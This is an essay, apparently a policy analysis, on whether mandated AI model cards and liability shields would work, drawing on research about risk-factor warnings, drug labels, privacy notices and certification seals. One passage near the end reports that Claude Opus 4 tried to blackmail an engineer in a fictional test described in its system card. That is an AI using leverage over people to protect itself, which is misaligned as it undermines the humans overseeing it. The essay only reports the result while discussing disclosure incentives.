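*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) examines how judges rule on whether a company's warnings qualify for the safe harbor. The 2018 working paper of the same title covers 409 such opinions from 1996 to 2015. Judges accepted the warnings in 264 cases and rejected them in 145.

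Judges praised warnings as specific or tailored to the company in 57 opinions and faulted them as vague or boilerplate in 35. But in 30 opinions they counted the amount of text in a warning's favour, and one of these noted that Motorola's risk factors ran beyond eight pages. Another 13 cited the text's similarity to warnings that earlier courts had accepted, and 47 gave no clear explanation. The most common reason for rejecting a warning, in 51 opinions, was that it left out a material risk.

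For their statistical tests, Cazier and colleagues used 144 lawsuits from the years after the SEC made risk factors compulsory. They measured three features of each company's risk section:

- **Length** is the number of words, compared with the section of the company whose business is most similar.
- **Specificity** is the share of specific terms, counted much as Dyer and colleagues counted them and again compared with that company's.
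- **Standardisation** is the share of the text in sentences that rely on three-word phrases common in the industry. A sentence counts if it has at least ten such phrases, or if they make up at least a tenth of its phrases.

They then tested whether each feature predicted the judge's ruling, controlling for factors including the company's size, riskiness, industry and location. They ran the same tests on reviews by the SEC's staff, who send a company a comment letter when they see a problem in its filings. That sample has about 33,000 annual filings, of which about 1,600 drew a letter about risk factors.

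| Feature of the risk section | Judges | SEC staff |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | Faulted it less often | No clear difference |
| Less specific | Faulted it less often | No clear difference once the other features are included |
| More standardised within the industry | No clear difference | Faulted it less often |

Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in length lowered the estimated probability of an unfavourable ruling by 7.6 percent, and the same move in vagueness lowered it by 13.7 percent. The effect of length was statistically weaker after the researchers controlled for the topics each section covered.

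This is close to the opposite of what Congress asked for. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* describes it as well settled that warnings that could apply to any company provide inadequate protection, and judges do reject some warnings on that ground. But a vague warning covers more of the things that might go wrong than a specific one does. "May be inaccurate for some patients" covers kidney disease, liver disease and pregnancy. If the warning mentioned only kidney disease, a patient with liver disease could fault the developer for the omission.

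The same move towards industry-standard wording had a much smaller effect on the SEC's staff, lowering the probability that they sent a letter by only about 0.5 percent. In a random sample of 200 letters, the staff often asked for more specific information, so they seem to want detail once they decide to write. They also asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only 7 times, which helps explain why risk sections grow.

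Wording common across the whole stock market made no difference to the SEC's staff, but companies seem to benefit from sounding like their direct competitors. That is worrying for a bill that judges a model card by comparing it with its peers.

The study can't prove that vagueness caused the better rulings because, as Cazier and colleagues note, the longer, vaguer sections may have been better in ways the study didn't measure. It also includes only cases that investors chose to bring. If lawyers sue companies with candid, specific warnings only when they have strong evidence, those warnings will seem to protect companies less than they do.

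The published version also finds that when a judge accepts a company's wording, other companies in the industry borrow it more often, and that rulings on risk factors lead them to lengthen their own. The first model card a judge accepts under the RISE Act might therefore become a template for the whole industry.

### Facebook's warning about something that had already happened

Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that third parties could gain improper access to users' data and misuse it. It didn't mention that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already obtained data on tens of millions of users, which Facebook had known about since 2015. Facebook's shares fell after newspapers reported the scale of the misuse in 2018, and investors sued.

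The Ninth Circuit let the claim over this warning proceed in 2023. It reasoned that a company can mislead investors by describing an event as a possibility when it has already happened, even if the company doesn't yet know how much harm will follow. The Supreme Court heard arguments in November 2024 but dismissed the case without deciding it. Lower courts remain split on when a company must disclose that a risk has materialised (*Clarifying the Legal Standard for Risk Factor Disclosures*, Today's General Counsel, 2025).

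Companies' lawyers object that a warning describes only the future. Eichenberger and Zelichov argue in *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk for Companies* that courts should use risk factors only to decide whether to excuse liability, not to impose it. Bloomberg Government reports that the stock exchange operator Nasdaq has asked the SEC to state in its rules that risk factors are only forward-looking. The objection has some merit, because a company that fears a lawsuit over every "could" will add still more text. But most readers who see "could" will assume that the event hasn't happened.

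The same issue would arise if a model card said that the tool *could* give kidney patients the wrong dose after engineers had seen it do so in 31 of 100 tests. That sentence would be misleading under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, but Nasdaq's proposal would allow a similar one in the company's risk factors. A patient could also argue that a warning phrased as a possibility doesn't satisfy the RISE Act, which requires developers to tell professionals about *known* limitations and failure modes.

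### The Texas list of medical risks

Since the late 1970s, a Texas state panel of six doctors and three lawyers has decided which risks doctors must disclose for which procedures, so judges mostly don't have to decide whether a warning is good enough. For a hysterectomy, the list includes sterility, injury to the bladder and uncontrollable leakage of urine. If the patient signs a form that states the listed risks, the court presumes that the doctor disclosed enough. If the doctor fails to disclose them, the court presumes that the failure was negligent.

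Both presumptions are legally rebuttable, but the first is hard to overturn. In *Earle v. Ratliff* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court indicated that a patient would have to show that the form itself was invalid, for instance because someone forged the signature or the patient lacked the capacity to sign.

Such strong protection is easier to defend here than in the RISE Act. The panel chooses the content, so the doctor can't earn protection with vague text. And the form protects the doctor only from claims of inadequate warning, so a patient whose surgeon carelessly cuts the bladder can still sue over the surgery.

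The list also has weaknesses. It covers a procedure's general risks, so a surgeon with an unusually high complication rate can use the same form as everyone else. It also depends on the panel keeping up with medicine. Where the panel hasn't considered a procedure, the ordinary law of disclosure applies. A similar panel for AI could require every dosing tool's card to include the tool's error rate for kidney patients, but it would have to revise its lists far more often, because AI products change much faster than medical procedures.

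### Employers' harassment policies

In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers an affirmative defense for cases in which a supervisor harasses an employee but the harassment doesn't lead to a dismissal, demotion or similar action. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. In principle, an employer that has an excellent policy but ignores it should lose.

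Judges sometimes infer fair treatment from the mere existence of something like a grievance procedure, without considering whether it works. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) looked for this deference in 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that it became more common over the period. It was most likely when the employee had little power and when the case depended on features of the organisation that the judge couldn't observe directly. The sample ends a year after the Supreme Court created the defense, so it is evidence about how judges treat policies in general rather than about the defense.

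Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs*, studied whether the programmes worked by tracking women in management at 805 companies over 32 years. They reasoned that reliable counts of harassment are hard to get, but women who suffer it often quit. The share of women managers fell after companies introduced grievance procedures, and also after training that told all employees which behaviour was forbidden. It rose after training that taught managers to spot trouble and step in.

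The number of women managers depends on many things besides harassment, so these results are only suggestive. But courts gave employers credit for measures such as grievance procedures, which may have made matters worse. A judge reading a model card's description of a testing programme would have just as much trouble telling whether the programme catches dangerous errors.

### As rigorous as which peers?

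The U.S. Senate bill puts its quality test in the definition of a model card, which requires the developer to describe the product "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers" and consistently with industry standards. The bill names no agency to apply this test, so a court would have to decide after someone had been hurt. Few judges or jurors know how to assess a medical AI evaluation, and each side would have to hire experts to explain it. By contrast, the SEC's staff specialise by industry, review every listed company at least once every three years, and can ask for changes before anyone sues. Even they seem slightly more lenient when a company's text resembles its competitors'.

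The court would also have to decide which companies count as peers. A startup that builds a dosing tool on a large lab's model might compare itself with other medical startups, while the patient's lawyer would prefer to compare it with the lab or an established medical device company.

The court must then decide which peer sets the standard. Suppose five competing tools have model cards that report error rates for six, four, three, two and one groups of patients. A newcomer would need to cover six groups if it had to match the best card, three if it had to match the middle one, and one if matching any peer was enough. The bill's wording allows all three readings.

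Under the strictest reading, if one developer published an unusually thorough card, the others would have to match it or lose their immunity. That could steadily improve the documents, which is the main appeal of a peer standard. But it would also make immunity unpredictable, since a developer could suddenly lose protection when a competitor published a new card. Judges who want a workable rule would probably settle on something closer to normal industry practice.

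If a model card is judged against those of its peers, it can pass with little detail when theirs have little too. Ordinary negligence law avoids this problem by allowing courts to find that a whole industry has fallen short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost barges in a storm that its crews would have heard about if they'd had working radios. The court held the company liable even though most tugs had no radios. The RISE Act's comparison with peers seems to abandon that principle for model cards. The words "consistent with industry standards" could restore some of it if a professional body published a demanding standard for medical AI. Without one, a court might treat the industry's usual practice as the standard.

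### Liability for what the document says

A developer can also be sued or fined if a document it publishes contains a false statement. Illinois's SB 315 penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, consumer-protection law covers misleading claims to customers, and securities law covers misleading claims to investors. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn companies in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that lawyers and regulators will compare the documents AI laws require with everything else the company says. They cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from 7 in 2023.

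The main example is a lawsuit against General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise vehicle struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the vehicle had stopped on impact, but the law required it to tell regulators what had actually happened. In March 2025 a federal court allowed key claims by investors to proceed, partly because the two accounts differed. The mandatory report to regulators made the misleading public statement much easier to expose.

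The court also considered two claims that Cruise executives had made about their vehicles. Investors could sue over the claim that the vehicles had "Level 4 autonomy", because that term has a technical definition that the court could compare with the facts. They could not sue over the claim that the vehicles were "fully driverless", because that meant only that no safety driver sat in the car.

That distinction again rewards vagueness. Pao and colleagues advise companies to document the basis for each claim before making it, which should improve accuracy. But they also call plain, nontechnical language the safer choice in public statements, and note that courts often treat general talk about safety as puffery, promotional language too vague to be true or false. A developer that follows this advice will avoid publishing a false error rate, but may do so by publishing no error rate.

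The fraud claims that the RISE Act preserves might not help the patient with the haemorrhage, even if the developer had invented its kidney results. A fraud claim usually requires someone to have relied on the false statement, and the patient never saw the model card. If neither the physician nor the hospital's pharmacist read it, the false results may not have misled anyone involved in the patient's care.

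## Who reads the documents and what they do with them

An accurate model card helps the patient with failing kidneys only if somebody reads it and then changes the prescription, the hospital's settings or the tool. Research on other documents suggests that the patient won't do this.

### Ordinary people

McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated in 2008 how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. The policies of 75 popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. From audience figures, they estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each policy once would therefore take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. Skimming each policy for one fact would still take 154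 hours a year.

The number of sites is the weakest part of this estimate. McDonald and Cranor had only weekly and monthly figures, so they multiplied the monthly ones by twelve and subtracted a quarter to a third for repeat visits. Someone who mostly returns to the same sites would need much less time. Their estimate of the national cost, $781 billion a year, is even less reliable, because $617 billion comes from valuing each hour of reading at work at twice the average wage. But even a tenth of 244 hours is more than most people would spend reading privacy policies.

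It might be reasonable to spend ten minutes learning what one company does with your medical records, but there are 1,461 other policies to read, and no single company can do anything about those. Hospital patients already get forms about consent, privacy and insurance, and a model card for each piece of software would add to these.

Few people try to read such documents. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, the contract that sets out what a buyer may do with the software, and most of those read only a small part of it. Their 2009 working paper, an earlier version of the study, found the same share even though it counted anyone who kept the page open for one second as a reader. The working paper left out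 companies that showed buyers the licence at checkout, where more people may have glanced at it. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), which tested ways of presenting online terms and privacy policies for the British government, reports estimates that from under 1% to about 20% of people open them.

Even people who look at a disclosure may not learn more from it when it is written more clearly. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) found that recommended practices for writing privacy notices, such as clear titles and concrete examples, had little or no effect on what people understood, what they revealed about themselves or what rights they thought they had. In an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, each respondent saw either a blank screen or one of six versions of a privacy notice. All six described the same policy but followed the practices to different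 degrees.

University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* reports that the clearest version of the experiment's privacy policy told people that the survey's organisers would sell their answers and give them to insurance companies. "People were very pleased with our policy," Chilton said. People who had seen the blank screen were pleased too. Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such notices are useless, so the two researchers circulated their draft before collecting any data so that colleagues wouldn't suspect them of finding what they wanted to find.

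In a related experiment, also described in the University of Chicago Law School article, Strahilevitz and Kugler showed 1,441 people excerpts from Facebook's and Google's privacy policies. Some people read older, vague wording and others read the current, explicit wording. The two groups were equally likely to believe that they had agreed to practices such as Google's automated analysis of their email, although a judge had found that the vague wording did not authorise that analysis.

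Disclosure has a better chance of working in medical research, because a member of staff hands over the consent form and waits for a signature. Even so, a review of studies from 1961 to 2006 found that only about half of patients and participants understood a study's risks. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviews 54 attempts to increase understanding, all tested in randomised trials. It measures improvement in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 means that the average score rose by about as much as a person's score typically differs from the average.

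Improved forms, most of them simplified, raised understanding by an average of 1.73 standard deviations, a very large effect. But in most of these trials, people only imagined joining a study. The effect was 2.23 in those trials and 0.57 in real ones, where it could be due to chance. In one real trial, a simpler form raised cancer patients' average score only from 69% to 72%. Longer conversations worked more reliably. Nishimura and colleagues give two figures for the average effect of these conversations, 0.53 and 1.03, both statistically significant. In a trial of 230 cancer patients, a phone call from a nurse raised the score from 66% to 83%. Only six of the 54 attempts involved longer conversations, and half of those made no clear difference, so the advantage over forms is tentative. Still, five minutes with a pharmacist who knows the tool's weak points would probably help the kidney patient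 more than any model card.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, conclude from findings like these that mandated disclosure in general rarely works. They define it as rules that make one party to a transaction give the other standard information for a decision, such as the interest rate on a loan. For this to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to supply it properly, and people have to find it, understand it and use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think these steps rarely all go right. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes, according to a summary, that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

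Their explanation goes beyond bad drafting. Many people would rather get advice than make complicated decisions. Simplifying a document can make it less overwhelming, but people still face too many documents. Simple forms also become complicated over time because lawmakers add items whenever something new goes wrong.

Disclosure can also do harm by taking attention from more useful information. It costs a small company nearly as much to prepare as a large one, which would matter to a startup selling a dosing tool. It can also weaken other legal protections. American courts can refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term, often because the company hid it. If the company can produce a form disclosing the term as required, the customer loses that argument, even if the form told them nothing useful. Ben-Shahar and Schneider treat this loss of protection as an unintended side effect, but it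 would be the main purpose of the document in the RISE Act.

Richard Craswell, a law professor at Stanford, agrees with most of this but not with the conclusion. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013), he objects that the pair never say what would count as success. If a study finds that 80% of people forget a warning, they treat the warning as a failure, even though 20% remembered it. When the warning concerns a fatal side effect, reaching even 8% more people could justify a good deal of expense. Craswell couldn't find any study among those they cite that compared a disclosure's total benefits with its costs and found the costs were larger.

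The comparison can go either way, as Craswell shows with an experiment on a UPS advertisement. UPS truthfully advertised that it charged less than FedEx for delivery by 10:30 the next morning, but 37% of people who saw the advertisement wrongly believed that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5:00 in the afternoon. A line of small print reduced that share by 8 points, to 29%. It also reduced the share who correctly understood the morning price by 14 points, from 47% to 33%. A warning about kidney patients could similarly lead doctors to distrust the dosing tool for patients it serves well.

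Craswell also distinguishes between helping buyers choose among existing products and pushing sellers to improve them. Disclosure can sometimes push sellers to improve their products even if few buyers read it. That possibility matters more to AI safety than whether patients understand a model card, but the comprehension studies don't test it. Ben-Shahar nonetheless told Congress that simplified privacy disclosures would change neither consumers' behaviour nor companies' (Ben-Shahar, 2017). The survey experiment supports the claim about consumers, but it varied only what respondents saw, so it can't show how companies would respond.

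Another law professor, Ryan Bubb, reviewed Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book in *TMI?*. Bubb finds their critique of conventional disclosure convincing but rejects a general presumption against disclosure and would test which kinds work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider have also narrowed their claim. In *Response to Disclosurites*, published in The Regulatory Review, they say they don't object to companies' reports to regulators or to ratings and reviews, and they concede that disclosure has had a few modest successes.

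Those exceptions cover much of what supporters of the AI bills hope for. Ben-Shahar and Schneider have in mind a confused borrower, not a hospital pharmacist or a regulator reading a model card. Their critique is strongest against any claim that publishing a card protects patients because patients can read it.

### Whether a few expert readers are enough

In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that a minority of careful buyers can protect those who don't read a company's terms. If the company can't tell who reads them, it has to offer everyone terms good enough to keep the readers, provided that there are enough readers and that buyers want broadly the same things.

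Suppose an improvement costs the seller *c* per sale, the seller earns a profit of *m* per sale, and a share *f* of buyers would read the terms and leave without the improvement. The seller makes the improvement only if *f × m* is greater than *c*. If the profit were $50 and one buyer in 500 read the terms, the seller would spend up to 10 cents per sale on improvements. If a third of buyers read them, as in a numerical example of Schwartz and Wilde's, the seller would spend up to about $17.

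Bakos and colleagues made a similar comparison for software. They estimated what it would cost sellers to include maintenance and support, and concluded that a seller would do better to lose every buyer who read the licence than to pay for them. That would probably be true even if readers were ten or a hundred times as common. Sellers may still offer decent terms, but to protect their reputations rather than to keep the buyers who read the licence.

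Hospitals are in a better position to get a problem fixed. Suppose 500 hospitals use the dosing tool and the developer earns $100,000 a year from each. Repairing the kidney problem would cost $5 million a year. The repair pays for itself if more than 50 hospitals would otherwise leave, and one pharmacist at a large chain might decide for all of them. In a market like this, very few people need to read the card, as long as they control enough of the developer's business.

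Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to relying on expert readers because the few people who study fine print aren't typical and so may want different things from everyone else. A company can also satisfy these readers without helping anyone else. For example, the cable company Comcast let customers opt out of mandatory arbitration if they notified it within 30 days, an offer that only a careful reader would find. Similarly, a developer could give a large hospital chain a special setting for kidney patients and leave small clinics with the default. This seems less likely when the fix is in the model itself, since giving everyone the better model would usually be simpler.

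They also doubt that consumer watchdogs need mandated disclosures, because watchdogs often test products themselves. A magazine can test a toaster in an afternoon, but testing a dosing tool requires thousands of patients' records and experts who know what the right doses were. The developer's own results would save an outside expert a lot of work, if the expert can trust them.

### Investors and their software

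Investors have more reason to read disclosures than almost anyone, since they can lose money by missing something, and they do respond to detail. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific companies' risk factors were, in much the same way as Dyer and colleagues. When the text was more specific, share prices reacted more strongly to the annual report's release, and analysts seemed better able to judge the company's risk. Companies choose how specific to be, so other differences between them may explain some of this.

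But investors can also miss changes in the text of public reports. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) examined American companies' reports from 1995 to 2014 and found that changes in wording predicted how the shares later performed. The share price barely moved when a substantially changed report appeared, but the shares tended to do badly over the following months. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. In the most profitable version of their test, an investor who bet against the companies that changed their text and on those that didn't would have earned 1.88% a month more than the normal return for the risk.

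These were public documents about large companies, and professional investors could have made money by comparing two versions. If those investors took months to react, a hospital committee that nobody pays to compare model cards could easily miss a new sentence about kidney disease. A statute could help by requiring developers to mark what changed since the last version. The RISE Act requires updates but doesn't require developers to mark them.

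Investors now use software for much of their reading. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used the SEC's download records to identify automated readers. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies that expected more of these readers produced files that were easier for software to process.

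Companies also changed their vocabulary. In 2011 two finance researchers published a list of words that signal bad news in company reports, and investors' programs began to use it. Companies with many machine readers then used fewer words from that list relative to negative words from a general dictionary. They could do this without any improvement in their actual results. If hospitals started to screen model cards for words such as "failure" and "unsafe", developers would soon find other words. If developers had to report an error rate in a fixed format, it would be harder to disguise.

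### Doctors and drug warnings

The RISE Act relies on doctors, lawyers and other learned professionals to read about a product's limits and protect their clients. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most American states already follow, a drug maker generally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. The doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the drug's risks against the alternatives, and the patient can't get the drug without a prescription.

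If the maker warns the doctor properly but the doctor doesn't pass the warning on, the patient's complaint is against the doctor. If the warning was inadequate, the patient can sue the maker but usually has to show that a better warning would have changed the prescription. A widow who blamed an antidepressant for her husband's suicide lost *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004) because she couldn't show this, and the doctor hadn't relied on the maker's warnings. The RISE Act's rule on missed updates creates the same difficulty of proof.

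The drug rule gives manufacturers much less protection than the RISE Act would give developers. Like the Texas list of medical risks, it covers only claims about warnings, so a patient can still sue over a contaminated batch. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reviews a new drug's trials and label before doctors can prescribe it, whereas the RISE Act requires no official to read the model card first.

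Drug labels also show how warnings accumulate when the writer has every reason to add them. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, used software to count the side effects on 5,602 American labels. The average label listed about 70, and one listed 525. No doctor can remember lists of that length for every drug. The study didn't observe doctors, so it can't show how many important warnings they missed as a result. But if a model card listed kidney disease forty-first among seventy possible problems, a doctor on a ward could easily overlook it, even though the card would be hard to criticise in court.

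When the FDA singles out one danger in a separate announcement, doctors sometimes respond strongly. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina et al., 2012) reviewed 49 studies of such warnings. Some warnings had large, immediate effects on prescribing, while many had delayed effects or none. Warnings about a specific drug tended to reduce its use the most. Advice to monitor patients more closely increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescribing to other groups as well.

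This suggests that "do not use for patients with kidney disease" would work better than "check kidney function before relying on the dose", because the second requires doctors to remember the check every time. It also suggests that some patients who would benefit from the tool would stop getting it. An FDA announcement has the agency's authority behind it and often gets press coverage, so a developer that quietly updates a web page would probably get a weaker response.

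### Who reads about AI

A US federal rule known as HTI-1 introduced something close to a compulsory model card in health care. Since January 2025, it has required makers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply with it. The rule lists 31 items, including the tool's purpose, the data used to develop it and the results of tests for accuracy and fairness. It doesn't require clinicians to look at any of this information. In December 2025 the US health department proposed to drop the disclosure requirement as part of a wider cut in its certification rules.

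A doctor with a few minutes for each patient is unlikely to study 31 items. The hospital that buys the tool is more likely to read them, although hospitals differ greatly in how closely they check their tools. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023, before HTI-1's requirements took effect. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run these checks. Patients at poorer hospitals therefore depend more on what the developer publishes, and those hospitals probably have fewer people able to interpret it.

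A hospital's own tests can also reveal things that a developer's card can't, because the hospital's patients may be older or sicker than those in the developer's data. The card still helps the hospital decide what to test. If it gives no results for kidney disease, a good pharmacist would begin with tests on that condition.

The documents that accompany the largest general-purpose models have different readers. Researchers score them, as Stelling and colleagues did with frontier frameworks. Lawyers read them for statements that conflict with what a company says elsewhere. Journalists look for striking results. In May 2025, news organisations around the world reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario. Anthropic had published this result in the model's system card, a long document on its tests and safeguards. Without the card, the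 public might never have heard about the test. But journalists would be unlikely to report an error rate for blood-thinner doses, so the dangers they pick out may not be the ones a particular buyer needs to know about.

This kind of attention can also discourage candour, because a developer that publishes an embarrassing result gets headlines it would have avoided by not running the test. Immunity from lawsuits wouldn't prevent those headlines.

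### Language models as readers

Language models make reading much cheaper. The 1,462 privacy policies in McDonald and Cranor's estimate contain about 3.7 million words, and having a model process them would cost far less than paying a person to read for 244 hours. A hospital could use a model to compare the cards of every dosing tool on the market and report each wording change the day it appears. That would deal with much of the accumulation problem, and with the inattention that Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen found among investors.

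The models still make mistakes. In the *Vals Legal AI Report* of February 2025, the best tool correctly answered 94.8% of questions about legal documents it was given. At that rate, a tool reading a 31-item card would get one or two items wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a hospital can reduce the remaining risk by having the tool quote the passage behind each answer, so that a pharmacist can check the few answers that matter.

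Reading a document more carefully can't supply information it leaves out. If one card gives an error rate of 31 in 100 for kidney patients and another warns that the tool "may be inaccurate for some patients", a language model can point out that the second card has no figure, but the pharmacist would still have to get the figure from the developer or test the tool on the hospital's own records.

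## Whether documents match what firms do

A pharmacist who finds an exact error rate on a model card still needs to know whether it is true. The developer can mislead the hospital with a false statement, such as an invented error rate. It can also publish a true but uninformative statement, such as "may be inaccurate for some patients". Or it can promise to rerun its kidney tests before every update, then delete the promise when the tests become inconvenient.

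False statements, empty statements and withdrawn promises need different remedies. An investigator with access to the test records can expose a false statement, and a regulator can punish it. Nobody can prove an empty statement false, so the law must not grant protection in exchange for it. A developer that openly withdraws a promise hasn't lied, so the law has to specify how long promises are binding.

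Much of the evidence on how often firms depart from their own documents comes from online privacy, where researchers can record the data a website or app sends.

### A privacy code that browsers believed

P3P, a web standard published in 2002, let websites describe their privacy practices in a form that software could read. It included a short code for describing practices on cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors. Microsoft's Internet Explorer used this code to decide which cookies to accept. By default, it blocked a cookie from an outside company, such as an advertiser, if the cookie had no code or if the code indicated that the company collected personal information without offering a choice. Posting the right code therefore got a company's cookies accepted, much as publishing transparency documents would help an AI company get legal protection, though the decision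 was made by a browser rather than a judge.

Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected P3P codes from 33,139 sites. Their software checked for invalid terms, missing required terms and contradictions, and found errors at 11,176 sites, about 34%. Internet Explorer would have accepted about 98% of the faulty codes, because it checked only for certain forbidden combinations and ignored anything it didn't recognise. Amazon's code was "AMZN" and Facebook's in 2009 was "HONK", neither of which is a P3P term.

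Some of these codes were misleading because of what they left out. Under P3P, a site that lists no types of data is stating that it collects none. By 2010 Facebook's code covered only how the company would resolve disputes, which implied that it collected no data with its cookie.

Many errors were probably typing mistakes, but thousands of sites had copied the same code. Microsoft's support pages recommended an invalid code as a way around a technical problem, and that code appeared 2,756 times, a quarter of the faulty codes. Another code, recommended in an article on the O'Reilly blog, contained no detectable error and appeared 4,360 times. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of the sites using it by hand. Half had no human-readable privacy policy, and none of the other sites' policies properly matched the code.

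The software could detect only errors visible in the codes themselves, so it would have passed all 30 of those sites. The true rate of inaccurate codes was therefore probably well above 34%. But a few web hosts account for many of the errors, and counting each domain once lowers the measured rate to 24%.

Cranor (2002) foresaw this problem in January 2002, objecting to a proposal to send Internet Explorer an acceptable code plus an extra term, which the browser would ignore, that basically meant "just kidding". Regulators in several countries agreed that year that a P3P policy was a legally binding statement, yet by 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had not acted against any company over a false one. Leon and colleagues expected stricter browser checks to reduce the errors, but thought sites might switch to errors that software can't easily detect. A court that checks only whether a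 model card has every required heading would likewise invite errors that its check can't detect.

### Claiming to belong to the US–EU Safe Harbor

From 2000, American companies could receive Europeans' personal data if they certified to the US Commerce Department, without first being inspected, that they followed seven privacy principles. Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, checked all 1,597 entries on the department's list against parts of one principle, which required an independent way to resolve customers' complaints. Of the 1,109 entries for current members, 348 passed.

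The 31% pass rate among current members partly reflects Connolly's strict criteria. Connolly failed companies that sent complaints to expensive arbitrators, some charging up to $1,200 an hour, and companies that didn't post their privacy policy on a public website. Without the rule about expensive arbitrators, as many as 455 companies, or 41%, might have passed. But Connolly didn't test the other six principles or look at how any company handled data, so some of the 348 companies that passed may have failed in other ways.

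The false claims of membership are harder to dispute. Connolly found 206 organisations that claimed membership on their websites but weren't current members. Anyone could have checked these claims against the public list, yet 112 had been false for more than a year, and one since June 2003. Outside seal programmes had vouched for 36 of the 206. Some genuine members published almost nothing. One company's entire policy was a single sentence claiming that its privacy measures exceeded the Safe Harbor's requirements.

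The FTC later obtained consent orders against six firms that had let their certification lapse but still claimed to have it (Foley & Lardner, *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*). Twelve more settled similar charges in 2014, and the FTC noted that a lapsed certificate didn't necessarily mean a company had broken the privacy principles (Winston & Strawn, 2014). The agency was punishing the falsehoods that were easiest to prove, so its cases did little to show whether members protected anyone's data. Galexia, Connolly's consultancy, reported in 2013 that compliance and enforcement had improved somewhat but that false claims remained common. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of American surveillance.

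Connolly also identified a perverse incentive for companies to publish no promises. The FTC could act when a company broke a published promise, but it was doubtful that it could act against a member that had published none. The RISE Act would do better, because a developer that published nothing would get no immunity.

### Certified apps and trust seals

An outside reviewer should catch some of these problems. American law requires apps for children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting most personal information. Under the law's safe harbor, a company can have an FTC-approved organisation review its app. If the app passes, the company faces a more lenient enforcement process before any formal FTC action.

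Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested 5,855 free Android apps for children. They ran each app for ten minutes on a modified phone, with a program tapping the screen at random, and recorded what the app sent. If random taps could make an app send a child's location, a child's taps could too, so the app couldn't have obtained a parent's verifiable consent. About 57% of the apps were potentially breaking the law.

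Of the 237 apps the team found with safe harbor certification, 24 (10.1%) sent location or contact details without consent, compared with 4.8% of the full sample. A third of the certified apps sent identifying data to advertising or analytics companies whose terms banned the use of their services in children's apps, compared with 19% overall.

There is no sign that certified apps behaved better, although the programme was supposed to give children at least as much protection as the law requires. But the evidence is too weak to conclude that certification made apps worse. TRUSTe had certified ten of the 24 offending apps, and the researchers could link only 24 apps in total, from seven companies, to TRUSTe. Without TRUSTe's apps, the rate falls to 14 in 213, or 6.6%. Most certifiers didn't publish lists of the apps they had approved, so the researchers had to search the web for their seals.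 The tests also couldn't account for every legal exemption, and the tapping program missed 34% of the data transmissions in a comparison with a human tester.

TRUSTe also sold general privacy seals to websites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, argued that a seal is good news about a site only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

that is, only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. If the certifier checks very little, the inequality can reverse, because untrustworthy sites have the most to gain from looking safe. That appears to have happened with TRUSTe. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with its seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest (Edelman, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*). A competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, BBBOnline, did better,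 and its seal was a modestly good sign.

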